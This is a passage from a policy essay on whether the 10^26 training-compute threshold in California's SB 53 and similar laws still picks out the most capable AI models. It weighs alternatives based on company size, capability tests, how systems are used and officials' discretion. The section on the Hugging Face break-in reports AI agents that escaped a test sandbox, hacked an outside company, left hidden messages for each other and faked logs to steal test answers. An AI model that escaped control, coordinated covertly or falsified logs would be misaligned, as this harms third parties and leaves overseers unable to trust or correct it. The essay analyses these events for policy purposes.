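GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but scored well below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss as a common speed limit for the industry, and these figures are a strong argument against it.

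The shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning is a weaker argument against counting compute, because SB 53's definition includes both. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it trained Grok 4. If other developers do the same, total compute will rise again even where pretraining compute does not. So far, however, the total has not reliably identified the strongest model. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less total compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model.

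### Distillation and reasoning at the time of use

In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of an original model. The new model gains much of the original's ability without the developer having to repeat the work that produced the original.

Training a model on another model's outputs can take far less compute than the legal thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, one training pass over all of them would take about 2 × 10^22 operations for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. That is one five-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. The developer would still have to pretrain its model, but it would need little additional compute to gain the abilities that were expensive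 to develop in Claude.

It is unclear whose compute should count when one model is trained on another's answers. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses on a model and on the "preceding foundation model" it modifies, but a model trained on another model's answers is not clearly a modification of it. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but that is much less than the compute used to train the model that generated it. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost exceeded $5 million.

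No training-compute threshold includes the compute a model uses after release. A reasoning model such as o1 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it generally does better on hard problems when it can write more of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, treats this extra computation as one of the main sources of recent progress. A user who lets a model work on a problem for an hour, or has a hundred copies work on it together, gets more out of it than one who wants an answer in ten seconds, even though the training compute is the same.

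A training-compute threshold fixes a model's legal status on the day its developer stops modifying it, even if users later find ways to make it much more capable. This would matter less for an export control on chips, because a faster chip helps with both training and use.

Companies can also deliberately stay just below a threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800, but this is probably the least important cause so far. Avoiding SB 53 mostly spares a developer from publishing documents and reporting incidents, whereas halving its training compute saves tens of millions of dollars or lets it train a second model. Developers have such strong financial reasons to be efficient that the threshold would have become a worse proxy for risk even if nobody had tried to avoid it.

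### Anthropic's disclosure

In March 2025 the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a note by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Readers of the note would have expected the next generation to cross that threshold.

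On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote that people overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, some of them considerably less, including models that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. Kaplan gave the same figure on the same day.

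This is the most direct evidence yet that the state laws miss models they were written for. Most AI companies treat compute figures as trade secrets, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's would do it some harm. The figures are also more credible because he used them to argue for a lower threshold, which he expected to bring in more models from Anthropic than from most of its rivals. However, a reputation for building capable models with less compute is valuable to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and he made the statement during an argument with OpenAI over how to limit the pace of development.

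Some outside evidence supports this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a research group with access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR measured the speed of progress, not the size of training runs, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Still, if progress doubled in speed while most of the company's models stayed under a compute threshold set in 2023, something other than the size of single training runs was probably driving it.

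David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has given a very different figure for leading models, about 10^27 operations. He and McCandlish may both be right. McCandlish was describing most of one company's models, so a few large ones could still exceed the threshold. Sacks was describing the leading models across the industry, and Anthropic thinks it is unusually efficient compared with the rest of that industry.

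The two figures may also count different things. Neither has a published method, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation, or abandoned training runs, or whether it measures the operations performed or the capacity of the chips. The last choice alone can make a large difference. If a model used 9 × 10^25 operations on chips with the same utilization as Meta's, the capacity of those chips over the same hours was about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. That closes part of the gap with 10^27 but leaves a factor of nearly four unexplained.

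SB 53 initially leaves it to developers to determine whether a model crosses the compute threshold, since they know how much compute they used and the state does not. The duty to publish safety information applies to the release of frontier models. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model in California, even if Anthropic has trained a larger one and is therefore a frontier developer. Anthropic publishes long reports on its smaller models anyway, so little has been lost in its case, but another company could lawfully publish nothing about an equally capable model below the threshold.

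### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. Without being told to, they also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

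According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, investigators found that the models were working as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision. They exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet, left hidden messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test they had been given.

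California's law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a hearing on 10 August Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He could have meant either of two thresholds, because SB 53 requires a report only if the model is a frontier model, which depends on compute, and only if the event is a "critical safety incident". That term covers four kinds of event:

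- unauthorised access to a frontier model's *weights*, the file of its trained parameters, or tampering with them or stealing them, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

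The published accounts describe stolen access and falsified logs, but no injuries and no losses near $1 billion, so the first three do not apply. The fourth might, because agents that fake their logs are deceiving the people who monitor them, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deceit. The state could have argued that agents escaping from a test and attacking an outside company demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have replied that the agents were cheating on the test. The state evidently did not take the broader view. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

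Most explanations from California point to the law's definition of a critical safety incident. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says that the law sets a high bar for what companies must report, and that campaigners want it lowered to cover hacks like these. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, asked for proposals to strengthen the law after agents had defeated security measures. One of its instructions was to consider widening the definition to include loss of control "such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

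According to IT之家's account of his post, McCandlish says the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. He may have non-public information about the models involved, but he concedes in the same post that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures. For that reason, and because OpenAI is a competitor, he is a much weaker source on this point than on Claude.

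State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, his earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered the break-in. That bill defined a safety incident more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of serious harm, but it used the same 10^26 compute threshold. If OpenAI's models were below that threshold, SB 1047 would probably have missed them too, so Wiener seems to assume they were above it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, another legislator, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, which fits either explanation.

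Published accounts of the proposals in the state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, leave the same impression as the order that commissioned it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. Neither account attributes the gap to the compute threshold.

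The harm definition was therefore probably enough to exclude the break-in from the reporting duty, unless the state misread the clause on deception. Whether the compute threshold would also have excluded it depends on how much compute was used to train the models, which OpenAI has not made public. If the models were above 10^26, a longer list of reportable incidents would cover the next such attack. Otherwise, OpenAI would have nothing to report even if the list included every kind of hacking, because the duty would not apply to those models.

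*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, records that OpenAI did notify the authorities in the EU. This does not show whether the compute threshold made the difference, because the EU's threshold is ten times lower and its list of reportable incidents is also broader. GovAI adds that even the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

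Missing an incident like this is especially damaging for a law like SB 53. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a group of researchers on putting the law into practice, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks that later laws can draw on. A ban that misses one dangerous product still covers the others, but when a reporting law misses the most alarming incident of the year, that incident is absent from the record legislators will use, among other evidence, to judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

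OpenAI partly filled this gap by disclosing the break-in and letting in investigators from two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's models came to light in a similar way, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. In November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that SB 53 does not require, and these may include the training compute of the models involved.

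## Proposals to move, supplement or replace the compute threshold

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology has to advise the legislature on whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model. Some people want to lower the compute threshold, and others want to keep it for a narrower purpose. Others would replace it with company size, test results, how a system is used or an official's judgment. The proposals differ most in what a regulator has to observe and how early.

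| Trigger | What a regulator must observe | When it can first do so | How a developer can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25, for large companies only | Operations used, plus AI revenue or research spending | Before training | Train more efficiently or distil another model |
| Compute as a filter for testing | Operations, then test results | Before training for the filter, afterwards for the tests | As above, or make little effort to find dangerous abilities |
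| Size of the company | Revenue, spending or capital raised | Once a year, from the accounts | Classify income and costs differently |
| Measured capability | Test results | During or after training | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to fail |
| Use of the system | Who uses it and for what | Once someone uses it | Forbid the use by contract, or keep the system in-house |
| Official decision | Whatever officials choose to examine | At any time | Lobby, or withhold information |

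### A lower line for large developers

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure. The duties would apply only to a company that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would go well beyond those in SB 53 and include hiring an independent evaluator. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough. In December McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations, which is the best argument for the lower threshold.

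The proposal would also close a gap in SB 53 that has little to do with where the compute threshold is set. SB 53 leaves out models below the threshold, but the proposal would require a covered company to discuss every model it offers to outsiders in a risk report due every six months.

David Sacks, who estimates that leading models use about 10^27 operations, has warned that a lower threshold would burden smaller firms. A threshold of 10^25 would do that if it were the only condition. At the efficiency Meta achieved and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size costs about $16 million, which a start-up can raise. But the revenue and spending conditions would exempt the start-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as exceeding those revenue and spending levels.

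The exemption for small firms also weakens some of the suspicion about Anthropic's motives. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a November statement whose signatories accuse the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". A rule that exempts small rivals is a poor way to gain an advantage over them, though large firms do sometimes want rules that only they can afford.

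It does leave out efficient small developers, and DeepSeek's V3 would have been below even the lower line.

The new number would also become outdated. At the pace of efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold cut offsets about 27 months of progress. Counting from Biden's order in October 2023, those 27 months ended in January 2026, before Anthropic made its proposal. Anthropic expects this problem, so it suggests that an agency review the criteria every year and says that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on capabilities.

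A lower compute threshold would not have settled whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic took most of its definition of a critical safety incident from SB 53 and kept the 15-day reporting period. It dropped the requirement of death or injury for stolen or maliciously altered weights, but kept it for a loss of control. Under that definition, the break-in would still have been reportable only if officials had read the clause on deception broadly.

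### Compute as a first filter

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued in comments on a draft of the 2025 report California commissioned on frontier AI policy that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk, and that compute meets these criteria best, though imperfectly. Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposed a two-stage scheme based on the same idea. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and regulators would restrict only those the tests showed to be dangerous.

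Cost is the main reason to filter models before testing them. Suppose a full set of tests costs $1 million. At the prices above, that is 0.6% of the cost of a 10^26 run and 6% of a 10^25 run, but more than 60% of a 10^24 run. A law requiring tests of every model would most burden small developers, whom many critics of compute thresholds want to protect.

Dangerous models below the compute threshold never undergo the test. This mattered less in 2024, when, as the article observed, the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 has since broken that pattern by using less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. The article also predicted that regulators would raise the threshold as each generation of models proved harmless. Raising it would be hard to justify after a year in which models broke into other companies' systems.

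The article anticipated some of this and suggested counting the compute that models use after release. It also mentioned a clause in versions of SB 1047 that would have covered any model whose abilities matched those of models above the compute threshold. A regulator could apply such a clause fairly cheaply by running public benchmarks on released models and ordering full tests of any that scored close to the best. This would have caught DeepSeek's R1, but only after anyone could download it, which would be too late if a model could help someone make a weapon.

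### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, proposed in 2025 that the law should pick out companies instead of models. Much of the danger depends on how a company works, including how well it guards its weights and what it lets unreleased models do on its own network. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during an internal test.

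A company trigger also holds up better as training becomes more efficient. A developer that learns to train a model with half the compute will usually use the savings to train more models or run more experiments, so each model may fall below a compute threshold while the developer's total spending keeps rising. A rich company that kept every model just under 10^26 operations would fall outside SB 53, but a spending test would still cover it.

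However, Transformer's article objected that money tracks a model's performance even less closely than compute does. A retailer might earn $500 million from products with some AI in them and pose no catastrophic risk, while a new laboratory with brilliant staff might earn nothing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill with thresholds of $100 million and $500 million, would face the same objection.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by combining several measures. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists revenue, research spending, compute, a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 AI staff. It also has a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems. Counting capital raised would cover a well-funded laboratory before it sold anything, and the capability requirement should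 exclude the retailer. A small team that cheaply distilled someone else's model could still avoid most of these tests.

Thresholds based on revenue or research spending depend more on accounting choices than on engineering. A search company that shows AI answers beside its advertisements could attribute much or little of its revenue to AI. Research spending is harder to hide, because a large part of it pays for chips, and the sellers also keep records. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the revenue threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

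Inflation also lowers the real value of fixed dollar thresholds. Anthropic would adjust its $500 million figure, and the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have adjusted its dollar amounts every year. SB 53's definition does not adjust its $500 million figure.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Testing what a model can do measures something closer to the target harm than any financial measure does. The EU's AI Act already defines its category by capability and uses compute only to presume that a model has it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would go further and sort models into published hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The levels are based on how US agencies grade nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Standards, health, defence and intelligence agencies would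 have six months to publish them.

According to the same proposal, there is no agreed way to identify when a model becomes dangerous. The comparison with pathogens also fails because of timing. A laboratory usually knows which virus it is about to receive and can prepare the right room, whereas a developer learns what a model can do only after much of the training, when thieves may already have something worth stealing. A duty to protect the model therefore has to apply before the developer runs the test that would trigger it.

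Tests also show only the minimum a model can do. If a tester fails to get a model to write working malware, someone with more time or better tools may still succeed, so a developer that wants a low score can put less effort into testing. OpenAI's plan for federal rules does not solve this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan was far more specific about overriding state law than about measurement methods or thresholds.

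Testing would work better if outside evaluators had a duty to test thoroughly and if the tests were repeated during training. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as expired once an assumption fails. A model could then lose its clean result when users connected it to new tools, even though this would not change its count of training operations.

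Lawmakers also have to choose between a fixed level of capability and a relative one. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. That definition changes as the best systems improve, which suits the EU's aim but not California's, because SB 53 targets a fixed amount of harm.

### The use people make of a system

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it ignored whether companies used a model in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. The AI Act regulates some systems by their use, whatever their compute, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The case for regulating by use is strong when the harm comes from the decision. A small model can reject qualified applicants as unfairly as a large one, and the employer that installed it knows what it is for. Transformer's article supports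 compute thresholds but agrees that they are a poor tool against racial bias or fake sexual images.

According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), the state's 2025 expert report called for regulators to weigh a model's "downstream footprint" alongside risk evaluations and size. The number of people or businesses that rely on a model is a reasonable guide to how far its faults will spread.

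A law triggered by use can miss deliberate misuse, because nobody registers a plan to build a biological weapon, and a developer can forbid that use in its contract without preventing it. Harm can also occur without a customer, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law could cover such cases only if it treated the developer's own testing and research as uses.

California may soon limit one particular use of compute. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a recommendation from the state's November 2026 report that would let the state cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research. CalMatters adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A cap would give companies a reason to describe research as product work, or to keep a person nominally in charge of it, so the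 definition of automated research would matter at least as much as the size of the cap.

### Leaving the choice to officials

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers of certain advanced AI systems to give the government access before release. Officials would decide which systems the scheme covered. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, has also proposed an official definition. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) casts doubt on whether the scheme was really voluntary, because the government backed it with the threat of export controls.

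The government used that threat almost immediately. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Later that month, according to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. In both cases, the government was concerned about hacking.

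No numerical threshold in a statute could have worked that fast. Officials responded to what particular models could do, regardless of how many operations had gone into them. Hashim thinks it was good that the government acted, even though it had no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release.

Without such standards, a developer cannot tell in advance which models will need approval, and officials can favour one company or punish another without having to explain why. The government had already set its chip limits to fit the products the President wanted to sell to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order against Anthropic an unprecedented use of export-control law because it restricted who could use a model.

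Defenders of official discretion can reply that a statute could limit it. Anthropic, which had more reason than most to want limits, listed several in its June framework. Under these, an agency might be able to act only on specified violations and might have to ask a court for each remedy, and it would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards. These limits would slow officials, so a statute would also need an emergency procedure, such as the temporary measures Anthropic suggests for imminent catastrophes.

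### Who can change the number

LawAI called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because it expected any threshold to go wrong unless it was updated. Europe and California have very different arrangements for updating their thresholds.

The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include benchmark results, the size of the model and its training data, and the number of users. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months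 after the designation.

These powers complement each other, because raising the threshold would drop models that have fallen behind and designation could still cover an unusually efficient one. But in December 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 operations. The Commission had published guidelines in 2025 on how to count them, and its power to fine developers of these models began only in August 2026, so it had little enforcement experience to draw on.

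California legislators twice considered giving officials similar power, but neither proposal became law. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set new compute thresholds by regulation, and the original definition would have stayed in force if the agency missed its deadline of 1 January 2027. Newsom vetoed the bill. In SB 53, legislators replaced the Attorney General's proposed power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

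The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Lori Trahan revised in November, could therefore determine the definition if Congress passed it. The department must also aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Company accounts do well on all three criteria, and capability tests do badly. Compute is simple and known early, but outsiders cannot yet verify it, as the conflicting figures from Sacks and McCandlish show.

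SB 53 also tells the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier". The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports this focus and argues that the law's value depends on California updating what counts as frontier. But if the frontier advances, the department could recommend a higher threshold while last year's models can still cause the harm the law targets. An instruction to cover models that could contribute materially to a catastrophe would fit the law's purpose better.

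The department took comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due on 1 January 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the same deadline every year after that, with no end date. The law changes only if the legislature then passes a bill. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the first report. If the compute needed for a given performance still halves every eight months, it would fall by a factor of 2.8 over that year, compared with 1.3 over the three months that European lawmakers have to object. An urgency bill takes effect immediately but needs two-thirds of each house. Democrats hold that many seats, according to Wiblin, so delay in California is mostly a political choice.

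The November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, may make the compute threshold less important. The Governor of California says it recommends baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Taken literally, that would cover even two people adapting a free model. However, the recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk, and other accounts suggest a narrower scope. Wiblin describes oversight of every major AI company, and CalMatters reports that developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut them down. CalMatters lists no new compute figure among the recommendations.

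If the legislature adopts the standards, it will still have to define "large", and 10^26 is the obvious number to reuse. Legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### How courts would treat a challenge

The cases on filled milk, greenhouse gases and mad cow disease did not involve AI, so any claim about how courts would apply them to a compute threshold is a prediction.

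A developer who thought California's 10^26 threshold was outdated could cite *Chastleton* and argue that the facts behind the law have changed. Under rational-basis review, as in *Carolene Products*, California could reply that large training runs still produce many of the strongest models, or that anyone who can pay for such a run can afford the paperwork. Either reason would probably be enough to uphold the law. Evidence that strong models fall outside the law, such as McCandlish's disclosure, would help the developer very little, because a legislature may address a problem one part at a time.

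The developer's most useful precedent would be *Milnot* (1972). A company with a mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations could point to a better one trained with 9 × 10^25, as Milnot had pointed to rival imitation milks. But no higher court reviewed that decision, and the Supreme Court accepted an equally odd mileage trigger in the railway case of 1968. Since SB 53 mainly requires documents and reports, few developers would have much reason to spend years litigating.

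A free speech challenge would be stronger because SB 53 requires companies to publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied the strictest constitutional test to parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, and held that those parts probably failed it. California would answer that safety information about a product is closer to a warning label, which courts review more leniently. If a court did apply a strict test, the state would have to show that the law closely fits the danger. Evidence of drift, which has almost no effect under rational-basis review, could then decide the case.

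Wiblin expects a court challenge to be a bigger risk to California's new plans than an act of Congress. Opponents could also argue that California is burdening the national market, but that argument does not depend on whether the threshold is outdated.

If Congress wrote 10^25 into a statute, *Utility Air* would prevent a federal agency from changing it without clear permission. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria every year and suggests that rulemaking might help keep guidance current, but it doesn't make clear whether the agency could change the number, which the power to review alone would not allow. Congress could settle this with one sentence letting the agency raise or lower the figure and, ideally, listing the evidence it must consider.

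If the agency chose the number itself, courts would ask for its reasons. The show-horse case suggests that the agency would have to reconsider the number, or at least explain itself, if a company's disclosures disproved an assumption behind it. *Utility Air* also creates a problem for the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, since Scalia wanted clear authority from Congress before an agency could claim a major new power under an old law. The department would reply that Congress gave it broad control over transfers of sensitive technology, and courts usually defer more to the executive on national security.

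European institutions have a legal duty under *Staebelow* to adapt their rules to new evidence, and the AI Act adds its own instruction to update the threshold. A developer whose model had crossed 10^25 but was years behind the best models would first use the Act's procedure to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission refused, the developer could sue in the EU's General Court and challenge the threshold itself in the same case. The judges would probably intervene only if the Commission had made an obvious error, so the developer would do better to argue about its own model than about the threshold.

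Challenging the Commission for missing dangerous models would be harder. A member state or the European Parliament could sue it for failing to act, but a private person generally cannot force it to adopt a rule that applies to everyone.
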